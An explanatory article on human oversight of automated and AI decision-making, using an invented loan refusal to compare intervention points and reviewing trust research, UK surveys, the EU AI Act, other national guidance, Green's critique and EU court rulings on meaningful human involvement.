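# Human intervention in AI decision-making: why guidance asks for it, and whether it prevents errors and builds trust

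## Automated decisions, intervention points and trust

In an automated decision, software determines the outcome for a person or a case. Lenders make such decisions about loans, employers about job applicants, and welfare agencies about who is eligible for a benefit and whose claim looks fraudulent. The software may be an AI model that has learned patterns from past cases or a set of rules written by people. A wrong refusal harms the applicant equally in either case, and *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing on the subject from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), covers both.

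Most organisations put a person somewhere in the process. An intervention point is a stage at which a person can check, change, stop or reverse what the system does. Human oversight means monitoring a system's operation and outputs with the power to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also define oversight in terms of monitoring and intervention, and insist that an organisation must deliberately give particular people the job and train them for it.

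In decision support, a system gives a score or recommendation and a person makes the decision. In data protection law, a solely automated decision is one that an organisation makes without meaningful human involvement. Courts and regulators have specified that meaningful involvement must come from someone who can influence the outcome and who weighs the case rather than merely confirming the output. In practice, decision support and solely automated decisions can be hard to tell apart. If a clerk accepts a recommendation mainly because the computer produced it, the applicant effectively gets the computer's decision. The EDPS notes that some scholars call this "quasi-automation".

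### A loan application from start to finish

In this invented example, Dana, a joiner, applies on a lender's website to borrow £8,000 for a van. She enters her income, rent, work history and address. The lender's software adds her file from a credit reference agency and passes everything to a scoring model, which the lender (the system's deployer) bought from another company (its provider). The model estimates the chance that Dana will fail to repay. The lender has set the software to approve the loan if the estimate is under 5% and refuse it if the estimate is over 15%. A member of staff decides anything in between. Dana's estimate is 17%, and she receives a refusal within seconds.

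Now suppose that this lender has three problems. Dana's credit file contains a missed payment that belongs to a previous tenant at her address, which adds 10 percentage points to her estimate. The model also overrates the risk of people who, like Dana, have taken a year or more out of paid work to look after a child, which adds another 3 points. Without these errors, her estimate would be 4% and she would have her van. The third problem, which doesn't affect Dana, is a broken data feed that records every applicant's income as zero one Tuesday in March.

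A person could step in at six points, starting with design and testing. Before launch, the lender's analysts see how the model performs on several thousand old loans, and they can change almost anything, including the data, the inputs, the cut-offs and whether to launch. If they think to compare people with and without career breaks, they may well find that the model is too hard on those who took one. But their evidence is incomplete, because the lender has no repayment record for people it turned away. They can't catch the error in Dana's file, because she hasn't applied yet. They also can't foresee the broken feed, although a sensible analyst would add a rule that stops the software from scoring an income of zero.

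Some lenders would have a person approve each case before the decision takes effect, an arrangement usually called human in the loop. The reviewer, who checks or approves the system's outputs, sees Dana's form, her credit file and the 17% estimate, and can override the system by approving the loan. The reviewer has a fair chance of spotting the previous tenant's missed payment if there is time to open the file and the entry carries a name. On the Tuesday, a queue of joiners and nurses with no income would look odd to anyone. The career-break problem is harder to spot because an estimate that is 3 points too high looks like any other, and a reviewer cannot detect the error from a single file.

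Reviewers also make errors of their own. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, as when a reviewer decides on the 17% alone and never opens the file. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's output even when it is more accurate than a person's judgement. A reviewer who does this lends to bad risks and turns down good ones on a hunch, and the lender's decisions may be worse than if the software had made them alone.

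Dana's lender uses a cheaper method and refers only doubtful cases to staff, those with estimates between 5% and 15%. With fewer files to review, staff can ask for bank statements or ring the applicant before deciding. They can't catch a confident mistake like Dana's, because an application with an estimate of 17% never reaches them. On the Tuesday, they would mainly notice that they had few referrals, because an income of zero pushes nearly every applicant's estimate above 15%. Referral also depends on how well somebody has written the rule for what counts as doubtful. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare eligibility system that should alert an operator when income records conflict with declared income. The EDPS also warns that a system with no explicit mechanism for handing over to a person may detect high uncertainty and carry on anyway.

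In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person monitors the system and can step in, but decisions go out without waiting for approval. The monitor sees a dashboard with applications per hour, the share refused and perhaps the average estimate, and can pause the software or send every application to staff. Live monitoring catches a sudden failure like Tuesday's, when refusals jump from 30% to 95% by 9:20 a.m. It misses Dana's refusal, which is one among hundreds, because the career-break problem has been there since launch and doesn't change the dashboard figures. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before an output takes effect. But loan decisions go out in seconds, which leaves very little time to act, and by the time the monitor stops the system, the lender has a morning's worth of refusals to reverse.

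After the decision, Dana, as the person affected, can ask for a review. At this intervention point she can add information the lender didn't have, such as a letter from her landlord showing when the previous tenant left. The reviewer can then remove the missed payment and reverse the refusal. But the corrected estimate would be 7%, which is still 3 percentage points too high, and neither Dana nor the reviewer has any way of knowing that. Review on request also depends on people asking. Many applicants with errors in their files will try another lender instead, and people who were given loans they should have been refused won't complain.

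Finally, an auditor can review a year's decisions together. Across thousands of cases and their outcomes, the auditor can see that applicants with career breaks were refused more often, and that those who did get loans repaid better than the model predicted. The lender can then have the provider retrain the model, or reopen old cases, though by then Dana has probably bought her van some other way or gone without. The audit is unlikely to find the stray entry in her file unless the auditor happens to sample it. Gaube and colleagues draw the same distinction with an example from medicine. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is doing real-time oversight, while a designer who watches for drift in a model's performance over many patients is doing systemic oversight. They add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties, and point out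 that some warning signs, most obviously unfairness between groups, emerge only in aggregate.

An applicant who learns that a lender has "a human in the process" therefore knows little without also knowing where that person intervenes. Even at the right point, a reviewer needs the information, time and authority to act.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves it. One can easily exist without the other. For example, Dana might trust a lender whose model is poor, or refuse to use one whose model is excellent.

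Much of the vocabulary for discussing trust comes from research on people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. They divide trustworthiness into ability (skill in the matter at hand), benevolence (wishing you well for reasons other than profit) and integrity (keeping to principles that you accept). A party can have some of these without the others, and ability in one task doesn't guarantee ability in another, so a question about trust should specify the task. Their definition is for a party that seems to act of its own will, which fits the lender better than the scoring model. A lender that advertises human review might well look more benevolent to Dana without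 becoming better at judging risk.

Mayer and colleagues' discussion of monitoring and control complicates efforts to build trust through oversight, because a control can replace trust as well as produce it. They observe that people cooperate with those they distrust if some outside mechanism will punish bad behaviour. A strong control system may even inhibit trust, since good conduct then looks like a response to the controls. They also propose that a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the perceived risk. On that model, human review could persuade Dana to apply by raising her trust in the lender, or it could leave her trust unchanged and lower the perceived risk, because she could get a bad refusal reversed. She applies in both cases, which makes it hard for researchers to infer trust from adoption.

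Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines. They treat trust as an attitude, which precedes willingness. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to reliance, which is behaviour, if circumstances allow. Often they don't, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to engage it. By the same reasoning, a loan reviewer may distrust the model and follow it anyway because an override takes twenty minutes of paperwork, so a low override rate is weak evidence of trust. The attitude depends on what people know of the system's performance (what it does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Lee and See match these to ability, integrity and benevolence respectively.

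Lee and See's most useful idea here is calibrated trust, or trust that matches how reliable a system is. Trust that exceeds a system's capability is overtrust, and it leads to misuse. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Automation bias is closely related to misuse, and algorithm aversion to disuse.

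A single overall level of trust can hide both too much trust and too little. Suppose the loan model is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones, and that four applicants in five are salaried, so it is right 90% of the time overall. A reviewer who is 90% confident in every output is calibrated on average, but trusts the model too much on self-employed applicants and too little on salaried ones. Lee and See say trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability make little or no difference to it.

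### How common automated decisions are

Only 1% of UK businesses, and 10% of large ones, used automated decision-making in 2024, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO gives these figures in the draft impact assessment, dated March, for its *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). They come from a government survey, the *UK Business Data Survey 2024* (2024), and cover only businesses that handle digitised data.

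Labels explain much of the low figure. The ICO defines automated decision-making as lacking meaningful human involvement, so many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and those systems are not counted. The ICO infers that prevalence is low because people remain involved in many systems, which is partly fair but takes the labels at face value. The survey's definition was even narrower than the legal one, covering only decisions made "without any human involvement". A lender whose clerk clicks "confirm" on every refusal could truthfully answer no, even if the click would not qualify as meaningful involvement in law. The 1% is better read as the share of firms that report having no human involvement at all. The share of firms where software effectively decides customers' outcomes must be higher, and nobody seems to have measured it.

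In the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 41% of businesses with digitised data used AI, and 5% of those AI users (8% of the large ones) used automated decision-making, or about 2% of all businesses with digitised data. This time, interviewers asked about automated decision-making only if a firm used AI, so the figures leave out firms that automate refusals with plain rules and no AI. Because the question's wording also changed, the two surveys are a poor guide to any trend.

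How automated finance appears depends on what is measured. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were using AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of AI uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Of the uses with some automation, 24% were semi-autonomous, with people handling critical or ambiguous decisions, much as they do at Dana's lender. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that adoption has since risen to 86% of firms. In government, the ICO reports that more than 100 algorithmic tools were on the public register by November 2025, including risk scoring for the Universal Credit benefit. The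 register covers tools with a significant influence on decisions, so it includes decision support that the business surveys miss.

The ICO cites figures in which 84% of organisations that have adopted AI told government researchers that they check its outputs, and 2% reported no oversight at all. The case for human checking rests on two claims. The first is that reviewers catch errors and so improve decisions. The second is that human involvement earns the public's trust, and that people who trust AI will adopt it. Either claim could be true without the other. A reviewer who catches no errors might still reassure the public, who would then be trusting a system that doesn't deserve it.

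## What official guidance asks for and the reasons it gives

Governments now ask for human intervention both to catch errors and to earn trust, but neither was the main reason at the start. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People could also find out and dispute the reasoning that a computer had applied to them. Under the law's first article, computing had to serve the citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights or privacy. French legislators were protecting a person's standing, so the limits on profiles applied even to accurate ones.

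The EU adopted a version of this rule in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated things like their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's current data protection law, descends from it. When the European Commission explained a draft of the directive in 1992, it warned that a computer's result looks objective, and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. This describes automation bias, but the directive did little about it, because a decision was arguably no longer "solely" automated once an official had taken part, even if that official gave the computer's result too much weight.

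In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which listed "human agency and oversight" first among seven requirements. The group added adoption to the argument, warning that people might not take up AI unless the systems, and the people behind them, were demonstrably worthy of trust. It also said that the less a person can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

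In May 2019 the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted AI principles whose preamble calls trustworthiness a key factor in the spread of AI. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, credits the principles with recognising human oversight as a critical element of AI governance, though the 2019 text referred more vaguely to a "capacity for human determination". In 2024 the OECD revised the principles to include "human agency and oversight" and to say that people should be able to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

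So something that French law had owed to the person affected had also become a way of getting that person to accept the technology.

### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets the most detailed duties. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which are AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI for a list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring that denies people a loan among its examples. Dana's lender is British, but if it lent in the EU, its scoring model would be high-risk. A lender that refused people using a hand-written table of rules would probably fall outside the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that not every automated decision-making system counts as AI under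 the Act.

Under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a lender can't avoid the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. There is a narrow exception for AI that only does preparatory work for a human decision. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's briefing, explains that software that points a reviewer to relevant data could qualify, but software that gives a specific recommendation or evaluation could not. Under data protection law, by contrast, a decision does not count as "solely automated" if a person takes a real part in it.

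Article 14, on oversight, applies mainly to providers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and the people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things.

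The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions. This duty would help on the Tuesday when a broken feed recorded every applicant's income as zero. A provider could comply with a dashboard that shows the sudden jump in refusals and a warning that the model can't handle missing incomes. The duty would help less with the model's bias against career breaks, because a provider can't warn anyone about a limitation it hasn't noticed.

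Reviewers must be able to remain aware that people tend to over-rely on a system's output. Article 14 calls this tendency "automation bias" and singles out systems that give information or recommendations to a human decision-maker. It is unusual for a law to address psychology this closely, but the duty is weak. The provider has to help reviewers stay aware of the tendency but doesn't have to show that they resist it, so a notice at the top of the screen might be enough.

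Reviewers must be able to interpret the output correctly, using the available tools. A reviewer with Dana's file should know that 17% is an estimated chance of default. A better tool would also show that one missed payment accounts for 10 of the 17 percentage points, so the reviewer would know which entry to check.

The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system, in any particular situation. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a human is in charge. It doesn't help Dana much unless somebody opens her file, and Article 14 doesn't require a lender to have a person approve each refusal.

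They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. For a lender, a safe state is a queue of undecided applications. For AI in robot-assisted surgery, which the Commission also lists as high-risk, the safe state has to be carefully designed, because it isn't safe for a robot to simply shut off halfway through an operation.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can drop this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though a false match in those areas can do a great deal of harm.

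The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that this wording remained after the July 2026 amendments. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell people when a high-risk system on the Act's list of uses makes or helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

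Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources as they like, and sets no minimum time per case or maximum number of cases per reviewer. If banks and other financial institutions comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law, the Act treats their monitoring duty as fulfilled.

It will also be hard to tell who is complying. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective human oversight. Its examples are the reviewer's awareness of automation bias and understanding of the system's limits. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is harder to check whether a clerk in the fourth hour of a shift is still aware of a bias. The inspector could add some wrong outputs to the clerk's queue and count how many got through,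 but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires such a test.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU had planned to apply most of them from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), one reason was the lack of technical standards. These matter to providers because the law presumes that a system meeting an official harmonised standard complies with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management.

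Official guidelines are late as well. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission promised further guidelines on the requirements for those systems, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Providers therefore have very little guidance on what "effectively overseen" means in practice.

Mayer Brown notes that high-risk systems already in service when the rules begin will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring model for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

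### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, has the clearest rule about when a person must decide. Departments rate each system from level I to level IV by how serious and how reversible its effects are. Software may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision and there must be "specific human intervention points" along the way, according to the 2021 wording that Green quotes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). The government amended the directive in 2023 and 2025.

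Tying the human role to the stakes saves reviewers' time for the cases that matter most, but small errors add up. If a level II system wrongly delays small payments to 50,000 people, each suffers a minor, reversible harm, and perhaps no human reviews any of the cases.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations that follow it define who oversees a system, document how they do it, and make somebody responsible for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST doesn't recommend any particular arrangement, and accepts everything from fully autonomous to fully manual. It also cautions that AI can amplify human biases, so that a person and a system together make more biased decisions than either alone. In July 2025 the White House called for a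 revision of the framework because of its references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, not because of its guidance on oversight.

Federal agencies have firmer obligations under memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025 to replace a Biden-era memorandum. The title itself links trust to adoption. The memorandum covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, monitoring them, training the people who operate them, providing suitable human oversight and offering people affected a route to human review or appeal.

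Australia's voluntary *Guidance for AI Adoption* replaced a 2024 safety standard in October 2025. It condenses ten earlier "guardrails" into six practices, the last of which is to maintain human control. The others include deciding who is accountable, and testing and monitoring.

These documents all say that a person should be able to step in, but they differ on when a person must. Canada requires a human decision above a certain level of impact, the AI Act requires that a human be able to override the system, and NIST leaves the choice to the organisation. None of them specifies what share of a system's errors a reviewer should catch.

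### Six reasons for human involvement

In these texts, governments and regulators give six main reasons for involving people: safety, the right to contest a decision, dignity, transparency, accountability and public trust. These reasons require different things of a reviewer, though the texts often list several together as if one reviewer served them all equally well. Evidence could also undermine some of the reasons without affecting the others.

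Safety is the most prominent reason the AI Act gives for human oversight. Under Article 14, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is thus a final safeguard, and the safety argument for it fails if reviewers don't catch errors.

The right to contest a decision requires less of the reviewer. Dana's reviewer only needs to read her landlord's letter and be able to change the result, even if the model is better at judging risk. Many data protection laws give people this right by letting them ask for human review of a solely automated decision.

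Dignity was the main concern in 1978. Green cites philosophical work arguing that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision calls for ethical and contextual analysis. On this view, human judgement is still required when a model becomes more accurate, and a clerk who clicks "confirm" without reading the file has not exercised it.

Human oversight mostly depends on transparency rather than creating it. The European Commission's AI Act page says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant or benefit claimant has been unfairly disadvantaged. Adding a human reviewer doesn't solve this problem, because a reviewer who can't see how the system reached its decision can't explain it to the person affected.

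Accountability means that somebody has to answer for a decision. Naming a reviewer formally meets this requirement, but the reviewer may be the wrong person to hold responsible, because they usually didn't choose the model, set the cut-offs or decide how many files to review each day.

Public trust differs from the other aims because human involvement could achieve it without achieving any of them. Applicants who are reassured by the words "a person checks every decision" may apply even if that person is bad at checking. A government that wants only adoption might be satisfied with that.

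### The argument from trust to adoption

Official documents usually assert the link between trust and adoption. The European Commission states that the AI Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer" and that, together with its funding and investment programmes, the Act will strengthen uptake. It gives no evidence there for either statement. It also says the rules aim to foster trustworthy AI, and it treats being trustworthy and being trusted as interchangeable, as though people would automatically trust systems that deserve it.

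The ICO explains its reasoning more fully in the draft impact assessment for its guidance on automated decisions. It expects organisations to comply better once the guidance explains what the law requires, including what counts as meaningful human involvement. Better compliance should mean that fewer people suffer from biased or mistaken decisions and that trust increases. The ICO also expects firms that are sure of the rules to be more confident about adopting automated systems.

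The ICO's evidence on adoption comes from surveys of businesses. In one, 34% of larger UK firms named regulatory compliance as a top barrier to adopting AI. In another, 37% of business leaders had no plans to bring AI into their workplaces, which the ICO attributes largely to a lack of regulatory clarity. These figures reflect companies' uncertainty over the law, not public trust. They would support the case for clear rules of any kind, including a rule that no human need be involved.

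As evidence of public opinion, the ICO relies mainly on a government survey in which 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input. But the figure doesn't measure whether adding a reviewer would relieve those concerns, or whether people who have them use automated services any less. In public services, they often have no choice. The ICO points out that people can't easily switch to another provider of welfare benefits, for example, so a claimant who distrusts the system will still claim.

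The ICO rates each expected effect of its guidance by how far the guidance itself would be the cause. It rates greater regulatory certainty "High" and improved public trust, which it groups with reduced harm, "Low". It explains that trust depends primarily on how organisations implement the law.

The ICO also considered a more extensive fourth option, which would have given detailed guidance on the stages of automation and specified which of them involve a person meaningfully, alongside a review of technical and organisational measures. The ICO scored this option highest for inspiring confidence and trust, but rejected it because it would have taken longer, cost more and been difficult for small organisations to follow. The scores are the ICO's own judgement, and it doesn't cite any test of how the public would react to the options.

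### Green's critique

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, wanted to know what these policies assume about people. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by their central principle.

Of the policies Green reviewed, twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. All twenty are laws or bills, and the GDPR is the best known. Fourteen emphasise discretion, meaning that a person must be free to depart from the output. Ten of these fourteen concern American risk-scoring tools for criminal justice and child welfare, and they include material from the tools' developers. The remaining seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", and Green includes the original 2021 proposal for the AI Act in this group. He found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven, but identified three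 common elements. Reviewers must be able to override the system, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the output.

Green found documents through searches, academic literature and news stories, and picked the American tools because they were controversial. The collection therefore isn't a representative sample, and little can be concluded from its proportions. The categories are more useful because, if he is right, each one fails in a different way.

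Green first argues that the policies have little basis in evidence. A restriction on solely automated decisions doesn't cover the many public-sector systems where a person already makes the final decision, and elsewhere an agency can avoid it by adding a nominal reviewer. A right to human review after a decision leaves the work of challenging it to people it has already harmed. Discretion doesn't help if reviewers tend to override outputs they should have accepted, which Green believes most studies show. On meaningful involvement, he argues that explanations can make people trust a wrong output more, and that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify outputs.

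He found that, in the documents, policymakers who call for oversight rarely cite evidence that it works. When they do cite research on how people use algorithms, they usually do so to warn that people rely on algorithms too much.

The second charge is that oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. An agency whose tool is too unreliable to run on its own can add a reviewer and go ahead, although the tool is as unreliable as before. If something goes wrong, the agency's leaders and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green wants them to fix the tool or stop using it.

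Green finds the same evasion in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never changes any is useless.

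This criticism only partly applies to the AI Act. Green complained that regulators seldom ban anything outright, but the Act now prohibits nine practices, including social scoring and some kinds of crime prediction. A provider of a high-risk system must also meet requirements on data quality and accuracy, so it can't offer a reviewer as a substitute for a decent model. The Act addresses automation bias by name, but Green's objection still applies there. If training and explicit instructions don't get rid of the bias, a duty to help people "remain aware" of it probably won't either.

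Green's argument is also limited in scope, because he defines human oversight as human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. That includes the reviewer with Dana's file, but not the analyst who tests the model before launch, the monitor who stops it on the Tuesday or the auditor who finds the career-break problem a year later. Article 14's duties to detect malfunctions and stop the system largely concern this testing, monitoring and auditing. Evidence that people are bad at second-guessing individual predictions doesn't show that they are bad at noticing a 95% refusal rate.

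Defenders of oversight have mostly conceded that reviewers are unreliable and argued about what follows. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person might have jobs other than correcting errors, such as giving reasons, protecting dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to specify which job they mean and design for it. Johann Laux, also a legal scholar, argued in 2023 that institutions should plan for overseers who may be incompetent or badly motivated, and put checks on them too. Both arguments give good reasons to keep people involved, but neither supports the assumption that a person placed next to an algorithm will catch its mistakes.

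### Justifying a system before using it

Green doesn't want to abolish human oversight either. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would require agencies to justify using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before they do so.

An agency would first have to show that the algorithm should be used at all. This depends on how trustworthy the algorithm proves in rigorous tests and how much the decision needs human discretion. If the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed, software could make most of the decisions, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. People should decide alone when the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, using the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

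If people and software would work together, the agency would also have to test the combination. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory studies with the officials who would do the job, then continued monitoring of overrides after launch. The starting assumption would be that oversight doesn't work, and the agency would have to prove otherwise. It would then publish its justification and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

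This would be slow and expensive, and a laboratory study might not predict how an official behaves with a full caseload. Delay could also do harm if officials make worse decisions without the system. But if an agency's case for using a system depends on reviewers catching its errors, the agency should find out whether they do.

The EU will soon try something partly similar. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the AI Act will require certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. These deployers include public bodies and, for credit scoring, lenders like Dana's. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* opened a consultation on the official form in November 2026, to run until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to send their assessment results to a market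 surveillance authority, but they won't need the public's approval. They will also have to describe their human oversight measures, which is much easier than showing that the measures work, as Green's test requires.

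## Legal tests of whether a human really took part

Data protection law gives people extra rights over a decision only when no human took a real part in it. A deployer can put a clerk's name on a decision the clerk never thought about, so regulators and courts have had to work out how to tell whether a reviewer exercised judgement or just signed off.

### The EU rule against token reviewers

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions that must hold before GDPR Article 22 applies. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR's own examples of a significant effect include the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which is what happened to Dana.

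Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In guidelines of 2017, the EU's data protection authorities interpreted this as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects. A company may automate such a decision only if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rule by letting companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

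The 2017 guidelines also say that a company can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. A clerk who routinely applies the computer's result, with no influence over it, doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who treats the output as a recommendation and weighs other factors meets the test.

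According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO, which was then applying the same article in the UK, said organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The law may treat those decisions as solely automated. A careful reviewer of an accurate model will also agree with it most of the time, so agreement alone proves little and the organisation needs some evidence of what the reviewer did.

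### A score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks and other businesses scores that predict whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about contracts.

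The German court hearing her case saw that this would leave OQ unable to get an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and that Article 22 of the GDPR would be easy to avoid if only the bank's step counted as a decision. The court also confirmed that the article is a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it.

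The judges gave more weight to what settled the outcome in practice than to who formally made the decision. A score could therefore be a decision under Article 22 even if a bank employee issued the refusal. But "strongly" is vague. It clearly covers a score that settles nearly every case, and presumably doesn't cover one that a loan officer treats as one consideration among ten. Most lenders are somewhere in between.

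### What a company has to explain

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because her credit standing was too low. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) reports that the operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the result, but its explanation didn't match the assessment the operator had used.

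The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. According to the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, the description must let the person understand which of their personal data the company used. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that sending the person an algorithm or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the person's right of access against the company's interest in secrecy.

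This kind of explanation would help Dana a lot. If the lender told her that one missed payment had added 10 percentage points to her estimate, she would see from the date that the debt belonged to the previous tenant. She might also learn that her career break had counted against her. But she wouldn't learn that it had counted for 3 points too many, because the lender doesn't know that, and explaining what a model did doesn't show whether the model is wrong. Dana's lender is British, so neither CJEU ruling binds it, although UK courts can take them into account.

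### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, most of them in the UK, brought claims in Amsterdam that, unlike those two cases, depended on what a reviewer had done. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that staff in Kraków had looked into each driver's case, and in 2021 a lower court accepted this.

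In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was much more than purely symbolic. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications or knowledge these employees had, and the drivers had no chance to be heard. In the Ola case, the court found that the company made automated decisions when it used fraud scores and earnings profiles to allocate work. It ordered both companies to explain their automated decisions to the drivers, and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to refuse.

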